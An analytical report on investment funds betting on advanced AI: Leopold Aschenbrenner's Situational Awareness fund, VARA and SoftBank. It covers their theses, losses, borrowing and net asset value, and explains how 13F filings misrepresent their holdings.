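He thought electricity would be the tightest constraint. US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, utilities had committed most of their spare capacity to long contracts, and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. Land and permits were scarce for similar reasons. Among components, he singled out high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, as constraints. He worried less about the processors themselves, because AI used under 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, and could take over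 capacity used for phone chips.

A shortage can raise profits much faster than sales. Suppose a memory chip costs $8 to make and sells for $10. If buyers bid the price up to $15, sales rise by 50% while profit per chip goes from $2 to $7. The profit disappears just as quickly when new factories open.

The scarce product also had to be a large part of the company's business. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wanted "AI beta", meaning shares in companies that already got a large part of their revenue from AI. If AI sales triple, a company that gets 80% of its revenue from AI grows by 160%, and one that gets 5% from AI grows by 10%. He said that for a while only Nvidia qualified. TSMC made Nvidia's chips but got only a few per cent of its revenue from AI, so even several doublings would hardly have shown in its total revenue. By mid-2024 he thought the opportunity was spreading to TSMC and to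 memory, packaging and power companies, and that Google would become interesting once its AI revenue neared $100 billion.

In *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, Goldman (2026) found the same reasoning in the fund's filings that March. She concluded that the fund was betting on electricity and computing capacity rather than on the companies that build AI models. But those filings leave out private companies, and the fund had bought into Anthropic in early 2025.

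The essay contains an argument against the trade. Investors in scarce goods need the scarcity to last, and Aschenbrenner spent much of the chapter explaining how quickly America could end it. He calculated that 40 drilling rigs could supply enough natural gas for 100 gigawatts in less than a year, and that gas power stations would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build. He also called packaging and memory comparatively easy to expand. If he had been right, the owners of existing power stations and memory factories would have profited from the shortages for only a few years.

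Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about the supply of gas turbines, but the shortage helped his investments. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, waiting times for the largest turbines reached six years, and manufacturers had sold out through 2027. Anyone who already had power, or could supply it without a large turbine, could charge more for longer.

### The case against software companies

Aschenbrenner's case for shorting software also began with unhobbling. In 2024 many start-ups sold "wrappers", products built on someone else's AI model to make it useful for a particular job. He told Patel that he was very bearish on these start-ups because they were betting on stagnation in AI. Fitting a mediocre model into a company's routines takes a lot of tedious work, which the start-ups were paid to do. An AI that can join a company like a new employee, read the messages and start on a project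 makes most of that work unnecessary.

Extending this to big listed software firms requires another step. A company such as Adobe sells tools to people who do a job, so it loses customers if AI does the job instead, and it faces new competitors if AI makes software cheap to write. Stephen Witt wrote in the *New Yorker* that financiers use the term "Leopold trade" for buying data-centre suppliers and betting against vulnerable software stocks (quoted in Varun 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*).

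By November 2026 Aschenbrenner was applying the argument to most of the stock market. He told his investors that more than 400 S&P 500 companies might turn out to have limited value. He valued America's non-financial companies at about $77 trillion and attributed $44 trillion of that to skilled staff and intellectual property, which don't appear on balance sheets, according to Huxiu's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). Superintelligence could supply both cheaply, so he expects investors to reprice them.

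Slow adoption is the main risk to the short positions. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a footnote to the essay that he was very uncertain how long businesses would take to adopt the technology. A software company with multi-year contracts can report good profits long after its product has become obsolete in principle, and a short seller has to pay to borrow the shares while waiting for the price to fall.

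The short positions also protected the fund less than they might seem to. Shorts in one industry usually reduce losses when the whole market falls. But when investors lose confidence in AI, they sell memory makers and buy back the software companies they had written off, so the fund loses money on both its long and short positions. This happened in July 2026, when AI infrastructure shares fell while software shorts such as Adobe moved sharply against the fund, as Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*.

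### Interest rates and the bond short

Aschenbrenner expects AI shares to stop rising before superintelligence arrives. He told Patel that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would eventually rise a lot, because companies would borrow heavily to build clusters and robot factories, while households that expected to be much richer would save less. Higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today, and he argued that at some point this effect would outweigh faster growth and shares would fall.

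He called his response "the big bond short". Existing bonds lose value when rates rise, because new ones pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 4% a year and trades at $100 would fall to about $55 if investors demanded 12%. He saw a serious chance of real rates above 10% before the end of the decade. He thought hardly anyone else expected this, so he hoped to find cheap insurance that would pay out if it happened.

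He gave no date for the switch from owning shares to shorting bonds, but placed it late in his scenario, when the world economy is growing by perhaps 50% a year. Heavy borrowing for data centres could push interest rates up long before growth gets close to that level. Two years later, in the interview *Dylan Patel*, Patel and the founder of SemiAnalysis discussed whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by 2030 could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. Such a rise would hurt a fund full of AI shares without any of the growth that was supposed to come first.

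### What changed by November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter, which soon leaked. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he kept to his old timetable, with what he calls full-on superintelligence in 2028. He expects about three ordinary years' worth of progress in 2027, within a range of two to six.

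This rests on AI taking over AI research. Aschenbrenner forecasts that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, will do half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. Ifeng reports that he admits he assumed the curve behind those dates rather than fitting it to data. He has better evidence that research is speeding up. AI agents now work about 19 hours for every hour an Anthropic researcher works, up from 0.2. However, agent-hours measure effort rather than results, and the agents' work can turn out to be useless.

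His view of who will earn the profits has changed more. He now compares the leading laboratories to jet-engine makers, which keep their pricing power because few companies can build the engines. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $1 trillion of annualised revenue by the end of 2027, about seven times the present level. They could reach that if, for example, 50,000 businesses each paid $20 million a year. Professional investors expect Anthropic alone to reach $120–200 billion.

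Anthropic is the largest private holding of Aschenbrenner's fund. He is also betting on memory and on computing capacity rented at current market prices, and he expects Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors. Huxiu summarises the strategy as owning assets that can earn high rents for the next few years instead of paying for advantages that are supposed to last for decades.

Memory is one of Anthropic's costs, so the more bargaining power memory makers have over prices, the less of its revenue Anthropic keeps. Owning both makes sense for an investor who is sure that AI will earn a great deal but less sure which companies will keep the money. Anthropic also carries a political risk. Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that an investor had to be right about nationalisation. If the US government took over the laboratories, shareholders might receive less than their shares had been worth.

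### VARA's thesis

VARA describes its strategy only in a short passage of its brochure about AI shares and options, which mentions both long and short positions. Hedgeweek's *AI hedge fund VARA loses 44% in July* adds that the firm focuses on companies it expects to gain from transformative AI, including those in AI infrastructure, data centres and power generation. VARA has not published a timetable for AGI or a revenue forecast.

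iter.ca infers the rest from the firm's investments, which extend all the way down the supply chain for large training runs. VARA has owned shares in a maker of optical networking equipment, for instance, perhaps because a bigger cluster has to move more data between its chips. It has also owned bitcoin miners, although the brochure rules out trading cryptocurrencies. The likely attraction is that miners already have large sites with electricity, which AI companies can use.

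VARA's early clients were mainly foundations, and fintool.com's profile of the firm lists its clients as charitable organisations and wealthy individuals. The profile also describes the strategy as long-term value investing, which fits badly with options on AI shares. The brochure is better evidence because VARA wrote it.

iter.ca suggests, on thin evidence, that the people who run VARA and those who invest in it are mostly close to effective altruism. This is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The firm's name points the same way. AI safety researchers use "value alignment" for the problem of getting AI to share human aims, and effective altruists describe people who share theirs as "value-aligned". Ties to effective altruism would also explain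 the brochure's warning about AI takeover attempts.

A foundation that pays for AI safety research has its own reason to want such a portfolio. If AI advances quickly, the investments will probably have risen by the time its grants become more urgent. If AI stalls, the foundation loses money but also has less need for it. It isn't public whether VARA's first clients thought this way.

Aschenbrenner comes from the same circles. He co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism chapter and worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity connected to the movement. Both funds expect demand for computing to grow faster than other investors expect, and both have bought shares in companies that supply it. They seem to differ in how they bet on falling prices. Aschenbrenner shorted the companies he expected AI to ruin, while most of VARA's put options, as far as iter.ca could tell, insured shares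 it already owned. VARA's approach depends on fewer predictions being right, because it can succeed even if Adobe does well.

China is central to Aschenbrenner's essay, which describes superintelligence as a contest between America and the Chinese Communist Party. VARA's brochure discusses the wars in Ukraine and Gaza under global conflicts but not a possible war over Taiwan, which would put both funds at risk by threatening the supply of advanced chips.

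### Being right about AI and wrong about prices

Before the fund had made any trades, Patel objected to Aschenbrenner that plenty of people understood in the 1990s that the internet would matter and still lost money, because they bought or sold at the wrong time. Patel also brought up Peter Thiel's hedge fund, which someone had described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner said that was what he wanted to build, and agreed that Thiel's had blown up. He said that not blowing up was "task number one and two". He wanted a portfolio that could survive a year of stagnation or a few bad calls, but accepted that the firm wouldn't do well if AGI didn't arrive this decade.

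His own historical examples support the objection. To show that a trillion dollars a year was possible, he pointed out that British railway companies invested about 40% of a year's GDP in the 1840s, and that telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. Both industries built what they had promised, and the technology changed the economy, but many of their shareholders lost most of their money.

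Patel gave the industrial revolution as an example, arguing that landowners missed most of the gains and that even steam engine owners made little because the benefits spread so widely. Aschenbrenner replied that the landowners should have sold their land and invested in the new industries. His reply does not address the steam engine owners.

After the July losses, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuing companies, wrote in August that the problem was oversized positions driven by conviction, more than the bet on AI itself, according to Huxiu. Elon Musk said in November that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots but that timing is extremely important on a curve this volatile.

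Aschenbrenner has conceded part of this. He blames an arrogant "West Coast attitude" towards Wall Street and says the market humbled the firm. The fund has stopped borrowing and shorting, and he is hiring a chief risk officer. Dina reports that he tells investors to expect volatility but promises that the fund's existence will never be threatened again, "even if we are totally wrong". But he expects to short again one day and possibly to borrow, at lower levels than before.

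### Whether the market already knows

Share prices reflect what investors believe, so a correct forecast earns nothing extra if everyone else has made it too. Patel asked why analysts who could read the same graphs hadn't already bought. Aschenbrenner said he used to believe markets were efficient, but now thought small groups of smart people, such as those around San Francisco's AI laboratories, could see some things first. A similar group had taken Covid seriously in early 2020 and made money by shorting the market.

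Analysts were forecasting Nvidia revenue of perhaps $120–130 billion for 2025 when Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay that it would obviously exceed $200 billion. Nvidia did pass $200 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. AI shares plunged when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and his research director had been following DeepSeek and bought AI shares. Duncan compared them to the few investors who foresaw the subprime mortgage crisis, but allowed that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

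These examples are reasonable evidence that the market underestimated AI in 2024 and early 2025. They are much weaker evidence that it still does in late 2026, when every large investor has heard the argument and many have copied the trades. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) describes online followers combing the fund's quarterly filings for the next hot AI stock. An advantage that depends on knowing something first shrinks as others learn it, and Aschenbrenner did more than almost anyone to publicize the argument.

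Aschenbrenner still thinks the market is far behind. In the November letter he estimates that share prices allow for only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's AI progress, and says that Wall Street is making the reckless bet. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) says the letter sums up how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have drifted apart. Both sides can see today's models, so they now disagree mostly about 2027 and 2028.

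### An author with a fund to sell

Aschenbrenner published the essay and launched the fund at the same time, and people who believed the essay had a reason to invest. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) ended its summary of the essay with a "reality check" on his background. Some former colleagues were harsher. One told Goldman that people who worry about AI destroying humanity think he "sold out", and another said many agree with his arguments but disapprove of raising money on AGI hype, even if the hype is justified. Others said he had mainly repackaged what everyone in the labs already believed.

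Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that he has taken the risk himself. The fund's spokesperson told Goldman that almost all of his net worth was in it. Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at Anthropic, called the fund a "theory of change", a way for Aschenbrenner to get people in finance to listen to him by betting on what he says. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but it doesn't make the forecast any more accurate. A manager with his own money in the fund gains from both the fees and the higher share price when readers buy the same shares.

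Aschenbrenner also had a personal reason to make the bet. He told Patel that a friend had called the firm a perfect hedge for him. If AGI came, his intelligence would lose its market value but he would own capital. If it didn't, he would still be smart and in his twenties, a fallback most of his investors don't have.

His view of Anthropic is the hardest to separate from his interests. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and much of the November letter's evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic itself. Huxiu objects that most figures of this kind come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic may well be the best source on its own research, but it also benefits when people think it is close to superintelligence, as does a fund that owns its shares.

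## SoftBank's wager on artificial superintelligence

SoftBank has far more invested than the two hedge funds, Situational Awareness and VARA. It valued its holdings at about ¥83 trillion ($514 billion) at the end of June 2026, while the two funds together managed $40 billion that spring. As a listed company, SoftBank also has to publish its borrowing, interest costs and losses.

### What Son has forecast

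Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, gives looser dates for artificial superintelligence (ASI) than Aschenbrenner, who expects it in 2028. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2024, Son predicted AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people within ten years. A year later, in SoftBank Group's *Message from Our CEO* (2025), he told shareholders that within ten years a few "ASI leaders" would generate value equal to at least 5% of world GDP. He wants SoftBank to be one of them and wrote that he was "staking everything" on ASI. At the June 2026 meeting, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), he again spoke of achieving ASI in the next decade, so his deadline has stayed about ten years away since 2024.

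In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) writes that he wants to bring ASI to life in his seventies, between 2027 and 2037. He now says ASI must be wise and act in harmony with human morality, as well as being far more intelligent than people. This makes the forecast harder to test, because AI could outperform everyone at everything and Son could still say ASI hadn't arrived.

Masayoshi Son wants SoftBank's assets, after debts, to be worth ¥1 quadrillion (about $6 trillion) in 2042, up from ¥74 trillion on 23 June 2026. That requires growth of about 18% a year for 16 years. By Son's figures, their value grew about 22% a year over the previous 16 years, but starting from only ¥3 trillion.

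Son denies that there is an AI bubble. He points out that people also called the internet overvalued, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft went on to grow enormously. But his examples are all companies that survived the dot-com crash. Son was right about the internet, and SoftBank's shares still lost more than 90% of their value after the boom peaked in 2000.

### From 5% of world output to an investment

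Son puts the 5% share at about ¥1,300 trillion a year, or $9 trillion at the exchange rate SoftBank used in that report. He applies a profit margin approaching 50% to this figure, so he is treating it as revenue. At that margin, the ASI leaders would together earn close to $4.5 trillion a year.

If $9 trillion is 5% of world output, total output is about $180 trillion. World output was roughly $110 trillion in 2024, so Son's figure implies ordinary growth of about 4.5% a year before adjusting for inflation. Unlike ARK's forecast, which requires the world economy to speed up, Son's requires only that a few companies capture a large share of an economy growing at its usual pace.

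Son doesn't say how much investment those profits would justify. Investors who want a 10% yearly return would pay about ten times a steady annual profit, or $45 trillion in 2035. Money invested in 2025 would have to earn that return for the ten years before then, so the profits would justify investing about $17 trillion. Investors who wanted 15% because of the risk would put in about $7 trillion.

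The 50% margin is the most important assumption. The 5% share is less demanding than it sounds, because wages make up about half of world output, so AI would only need to take over a tenth of paid work. But the ASI leaders could keep half of the revenue as profit only if customers couldn't switch to a cheaper supplier. Son expects a margin that high because he thinks ASI companies will resemble Google and Apple, which became more profitable as they grew. If competition cut the margin to 10%, the $17 trillion would fall to about $3.5 trillion.

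The margin matters just as much for SoftBank's own stake in OpenAI, which is about 13% and cost $64.6 billion. Suppose OpenAI took a quarter of the $9 trillion. At a 50% margin, SoftBank's share of the profit would be about $146 billion a year, more than twice what the stake cost. At a 5% margin, it would be about $15 billion a year from 2035. To an investor who wanted a 10% annual return, those smaller profits would have been worth about $56 billion in 2025, so SoftBank would have slightly overpaid. OpenAI will probably also sell new shares to pay for its computers, which would reduce SoftBank's percentage stake.

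### OpenAI, Arm and the data centres

By June 2025, Son had committed up to $32.2 billion to OpenAI. SoftBank has since committed another $30 billion, payable in equal installments in April, July and October 2026. By the end of September it had invested $54.6 billion, according to Guandian New Media's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's latest results.

SoftBank's largest holding is Arm, the British chip designer it bought in 2016, although OpenAI gets most of the attention. At the end of June, Arm made up 60% of the value of SoftBank's holdings. Phone makers have long used Arm's designs, and Son expects AI agents to need many more of the general-purpose processors that Arm specialises in. SoftBank has also bought two smaller chip designers, Graphcore and Ampere, and owns shares in Intel. It agreed to pay $5.4 billion for the robotics business of the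 Swiss company ABB.

The data centres are at an earlier stage. SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of American data centres. In March 2026 SoftBank announced a site in Ohio with 10 gigawatts each of computing and generating capacity, and in May it announced another 5 gigawatts of computing in France. If SoftBank builds all 15 gigawatts of computing, the data centres will use about as much electricity as 15 large nuclear reactors produce.

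The Ohio project has already contributed to a large loss. A SoftBank subsidiary had paid about ¥1.5 trillion by the end of September to reserve and buy generating equipment for American data centres, according to KIJIKUL's *ソフトバンクＧ7680億円赤字！データセンター投資を襲う逆風の正体とは* (2026). When the plans changed, SoftBank wrote off ¥457 billion of deposits that it couldn't get back. Changing and settling contracts cost another ¥140 billion, bringing the total to about $3.7 billion.

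SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company ordered equipment before settling the final specifications because of competition for generators, according to Ifeng's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. SoftBank may recover up to $2.1 billion through future purchases. KIJIKUL is right that the loss doesn't show that demand for AI has weakened. If anything, it confirms Aschenbrenner's argument that power would run short. But SoftBank was one of the buyers competing for scarce equipment, and the sellers kept its deposits.

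### What SoftBank sold and borrowed

SoftBank's operating businesses can't pay for all these investments. In the year to March 2026 it invested $44 billion. It took out $15 billion in bridge loans, short-term loans meant to be replaced with longer-term funding, and raised another $49.6 billion by selling investments and issuing bonds, according to Goto in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*. The sales included its entire stake in Nvidia, which brought in $5.83 billion in October 2025, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). SoftBank planned to put some of that money into OpenAI.

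It has since relied more on debt. Goto prefers borrowing against shares to selling them, because a seller gives up any later gains. In March 2026 SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, mainly to pay for OpenAI, and it has to repay or replace this loan by March 2027. From July to September it raised $56.5 billion, more than in any earlier quarter. That included:

- $11.9 billion in term loans
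- $10 billion in dollar bonds
- ¥1 trillion (about $6 billion) in yen bonds
- a further $5 billion borrowed against its Arm shares, which took that loan to about $25 billion

The group's financing costs more than doubled to ¥462 billion for the quarter. At that rate it would pay about ¥1.8 trillion a year, or 2% of the June value of its holdings. Goto responds to worries about interest by saying that SoftBank's investments have historically earned far more than its debts cost, citing Arm and the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Those are two of its best investments, and he doesn't mention the office company WeWork, which went bankrupt after SoftBank had put in more than $10 billion. A more practical difficulty is that SoftBank must pay lenders in cash, and its gains on OpenAI provide none until it sells the shares or borrows against them.

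### Net asset value and loan-to-value

SoftBank asks investors to judge it by its net asset value (NAV) and its loan-to-value ratio (LTV). NAV is the value of its holdings minus its net debt, and LTV is its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. The company's figures for 30 June 2026 illustrate both measures (SoftBank Group, *Net Asset Value per Share*, 2026).

| Item | Figure | How to get it |
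|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings | ¥83.11 trillion | |
| Net debt | ¥10.81 trillion | |
| NAV | ¥72.30 trillion | 83.11 − 10.81 |
| LTV | 13.0% | 10.81 ÷ 83.11 |
| NAV per share | ¥12,686 | |
| Share price | ¥5,963 | |
| Discount to NAV | 53% | 1 − 5,963 ÷ 12,686 |

SoftBank's policy is to keep its loan-to-value ratio below 25% in normal times and never above 35%. With June's debt, its holdings would have to fall by 48% for the ratio to reach 25%, and by 63% for it to reach 35%. Its leverage, calculated as it would be for a hedge fund, was only about 1.15, so it was in little danger of margin calls like those that forced Situational Awareness to sell.

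SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV) leaves out some borrowing. SoftBank subtracts the loan against its Arm shares from both its debt and its holdings. Adding it back raises June's LTV from 13% to about 16%. SoftBank also plans to finance data centres with non-recourse loans, under which a lender can claim the project's assets but not the parent company's, and it won't count these either. That is reasonable if SoftBank would let lenders take a failing project, but it might not do so for a site that OpenAI depended on.

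LTV can also change quickly. By early August, falling share prices had cut NAV to ¥58.3 trillion, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. With June's debt, that puts LTV at about 16%, and borrowing $20 billion for the July and October payments to OpenAI would raise it to about 19%. That is still within the policy, but much nearer the limit than the June figure.

### Why the shares trade at half of NAV

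Son thinks the market undervalues SoftBank. He compares the company to a goose that lays golden eggs and argues that the goose is worth more than the eggs it has laid so far. The eggs represent SoftBank's net asset value (NAV), and shareholders have usually valued the company at about half that amount. Its market value was ¥14 trillion in June 2025, when NAV was about ¥31 trillion, and ¥37 trillion in June 2026, when NAV was ¥74 trillion. The discount narrowed for a while between those dates, and SoftBank put it at 39.8% on its August 2025 results call, according to the *Q1 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

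The June 2026 discount was so large that SoftBank's market value implied a negative value for its OpenAI stake, its telecoms business and its other non-Arm assets combined. SoftBank's Arm shares alone were worth ¥55 trillion at the market price. Subtracting all of SoftBank's net debt and the loan against Arm leaves about ¥41 trillion, more than the whole company's market value.

Investors probably doubted that SoftBank could ever turn its Arm shares into ¥55 trillion, rather than thinking OpenAI was worthless. SoftBank owns about 90% of Arm, so trading in the other 10% sets the price, and a large sale by SoftBank would push it down. Net asset value (NAV) also doesn't deduct the tax SoftBank would owe on a sale. Some investors may also have expected Son to spend future gains badly.

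Arm also accounts for most of the recent rise in NAV, from ¥40 trillion at the end of March to ¥74 trillion on 23 June. To get the June figure, SoftBank updated only the exchange rate and the share prices of Arm, Intel, T-Mobile and its Japanese telecoms subsidiary. OpenAI therefore contributed almost nothing to the rise, apart from the effect of a weaker yen, so someone who bought SoftBank shares for exposure to OpenAI would mostly have been exposed to Arm.

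### Profits that depend on OpenAI's last funding round

SoftBank made a net profit of ¥5 trillion in the year to March 2026, the largest ever for a Japanese company. Its Vision Fund business, which holds its start-up investments, gained $46 billion, about $45 billion of it from OpenAI (TechCentral.ie, *SoftBank's Vision Fund posts $46bn profit thanks to OpenAI*, 2026). By then SoftBank had paid $34.6 billion for its OpenAI stake, which it valued at $79.6 billion (Digital Look, *SoftBank profits soar to 32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit*).

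OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so its valuation depends heavily on what investors paid in the latest funding round. If a new investor pays $10 billion for 1% of a company, the whole company is worth $1 trillion on paper and a 13% stake is worth $130 billion. But only $10 billion has changed hands, and nobody has shown that SoftBank could sell its 13% at that price. SoftBank is also one of the largest investors in these rounds, so its own purchases help support the valuation of the shares it already owns.

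SoftBank's profits rise and fall with the timing of OpenAI's funding rounds. It lost ¥1.1 trillion (about $7 billion) from July to September 2026, compared with a profit of ¥2.5 trillion in the same quarter of 2025, when it booked a large gain on OpenAI. Analysts had expected a small profit. People familiar with a new round told Reuters it would value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, which could bring SoftBank another large gain even if its business does not improve.

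SoftBank's audited annual accounts also leave out changes in the share price of Arm, its largest asset, because Arm is a subsidiary and accounting rules don't let a parent company book a rise in a subsidiary's share price as profit. Between April and June 2026, SoftBank's NAV, which includes Arm, rose by ¥32 trillion, while its net profit was only about ¥350 billion. But NAV is SoftBank's own estimate and isn't based on audited figures, according to a note in SoftBank Group's *「情報革命」に投資し、NAVの最大化を目指す* (2026).

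SoftBank's accounts are much better evidence about costs. They show what the company paid for OpenAI, what its debts cost each quarter and how much it lost on generators. Hedge funds don't have to publish any of this.

### How lenders and shareholders have responded

Lenders have been willing to finance Son's plans, as the record borrowing from July to September shows. This is only modest evidence that they believe in ASI, because a bank lending $25 billion against Arm shares worth more than ten times as much will probably get its money back even if Son is wrong.

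In March 2026, S&P Global Ratings changed its outlook on SoftBank from stable to negative, meaning that a downgrade has become more likely. S&P expected the commitment to OpenAI to weaken SoftBank's asset quality and financial flexibility, Parameter reports, though it said that selling more assets could help. SoftBank has been replacing shares it could sell in a day, such as Nvidia's, with a stake in a private company, which makes it harder to raise cash in a crisis. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) also noted SoftBank's growing reliance on OpenAI, which faces stronger competition from Anthropic and Google.

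SoftBank's shareholders approved every proposal at the June 2025 meeting, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2025 summary* (2026). By 10 November 2026, however, the share price had almost halved since early June. It rose nearly 14% that day, before SoftBank published its results. The next morning it fell by as much as 11%, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026).

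SoftBank's daily share price lets outsiders see how investors react to news, whereas a hedge fund's clients usually get a valuation once a month. But that price reflects opinions about Arm, OpenAI, interest rates and Son. Its fall since June could mean that investors have become less optimistic about superintelligence, or only that they think Arm had become too expensive.

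## What regulatory filings show about the portfolios

Unlike SoftBank, hedge funds don't have to publish accounts, so the best public evidence of what Situational Awareness and VARA own is a quarterly form called a 13F. Congress created the requirement in 1975 to let the public see what large investors hold, and any manager with at least $100 million in certain US-listed securities has to file. Many of the journalists, data websites and amateur investors who study the two funds' forms have misread them, because a 13F leaves out much of a hedge fund's portfolio and counts options in a confusing way.

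### What a 13F leaves out

The manager lists the US-listed shares, ETFs and options it held on the last day of the quarter, and has 45 days to file the list. Short positions don't appear, and under the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), managers may not subtract them from long positions. A fund that owns $100 million of Micron shares and has sold short another $100 million gains nothing if Micron rises, but still reports a $100 million holding.

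The form also omits:

- shares that trade only on foreign exchanges
- stakes in private companies
- swaps, which are contracts in which a bank pays a fund the return on shares the fund doesn't own
- options that the fund has sold to other investors
- cash and borrowed money

A fund's 13F won't show shares of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix bought in Seoul, or a stake in Fluidstack, a private AI cloud company. Situational Awareness bought into Anthropic in early 2025, but none of its 13Fs up to September 2026 could include the stake, because Anthropic was still private. A manager can also ask the SEC to keep a position confidential for up to a year.

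More than half of Situational Awareness's assets fell into these gaps. Its assets peaked at about $45 billion before the July losses, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, but its 13F for 30 June listed only $20.2 billion. The fund had about $10 billion left after the forced sale, mostly in private investments, so its private stakes, which the forms don't show, were probably worth several billion dollars.

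### Why the totals mislead

On a 13F, a manager reports an option at its notional value (the market value of the shares it covers) instead of what it cost. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and spends $20 million on puts that let it sell $300 million of other shares at today's price. Its 13F total is $400 million, although it has invested only $120 million and most of the total is a bet on falling prices. If those other shares then fell by half, the fund would make a large profit because the puts would be worth at least $150 million. But the 13F would appear to show a large loss, because the puts' reported value would drop from $300 million to $150 million.

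The total value of Situational Awareness's reported positions rose from $5.5 billion to $13.7 billion in the three months to March 2026. The Energy Mag's *Situational Awareness Deepens AI Power Bets, Adds Bitcoin Miners* (2026) attributed most of the increase to options. The breakdown in Arkolith's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* shows that puts account for all of it. The fund's shareholdings were worth $3.9 billion at the start and end of that period.

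| Date | Reported total | Shares | Calls | Puts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion | none | none |
| December 2025 | $5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.6 billion | $9 million |
| March 2026 | $13.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $8.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $20.2 billion | at least $17 billion | up to $3.2 billion | $5 million |
| September 2026 | $1.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | none |

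VARA's totals need the same correction. Its 13F for March 2026 totaled $20.7 billion, but derivatives made up 59% of that, according to Blarkad's *Value Aligned Research Advisors, LLC*, leaving $8.4 billion of shares. iter.ca described VARA as managing about $9.94 billion, the total from VARA's December 2025 13F. Half of that was the notional value of derivatives, but the figure was still close to the $9.1 billion of assets that VARA reported to the SEC on a different form in the spring.

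### From power producers to memory chips

Situational Awareness LP filed its first 13F on 12 February 2025, according to the SEC's record of the filing (*Form 13F-HR*, 2025). It listed six stocks worth $255 million, according to Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP*. Three power producers, Vistra, Talen and Constellation, made up 43% of the total. The rest was in the chip designer Marvell and in Vertiv and Modine, which make cooling equipment for data centres. The stake in power producers fits Aschenbrenner's view in 2024 that electricity would be the tightest constraint on AI.

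By the end of March 2025 the total had reached $1.0 billion, but $460 million of that was the notional value of call options on 20 million Intel shares. The fund had sold Marvell and Vertiv and bought Broadcom, the gas producer EQT and several companies that rent out computing power.

The fund traded much more often than one might expect from a thesis about the whole decade. It bought $45 million of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, in the first quarter of 2025 and sold all of it in the second. Blarkad reports that the fund owned $563 million of CoreWeave by the end of September. Broadcom was its largest shareholding in June 2025, at $328 million, but the fund no longer held any by September.

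Bitcoin miners also became an important part of the portfolio that autumn, when the fund bought shares in Riot and Cipher and added to its holdings in IREN and Core Scientific. It eventually owned 9.4% of Core Scientific. An investor who passes 5% of a company has to make a separate disclosure, which in this case also gave the price paid. The fund had spent $213 million on the Core Scientific shares by August 2025, according to Residual Research's *The Fund That Read Its Own Essay*.

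The largest positions at the end of 2025, counting shares and options together, were:

- CoreWeave, $1.21 billion, mostly in calls
- Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells generate electricity on site, $911 million
- Intel, $747 million in calls and a single share worth $37
- Lumentum, which makes optical networking equipment, $479 million
- Core Scientific, $419 million

In the first quarter of 2026, the fund sold its Lumentum shares and Intel call options and nearly tripled the value of its holding in SanDisk, which makes flash memory. By March, Bloom, SanDisk, CoreWeave, IREN and Core Scientific made up 76% of its stock holdings. It no longer held any of the power producers listed in its first filing.

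The $8.5 billion of puts covered mainly chip companies. The largest were on VanEck's semiconductor ETF ($2.0 billion), Nvidia ($1.6 billion), the software and cloud company Oracle ($1.1 billion) and Broadcom ($1.0 billion). The puts could have been insurance against a general fall in AI shares, since CoreWeave and the miners would probably fall along with Nvidia. They could also have been a bet that the chip designers would do worse than the companies supplying them with memory and electricity. A 13F doesn't explain a fund's positions, and it doesn't include the prices or expiry dates of options, which would help to tell these strategies apart.

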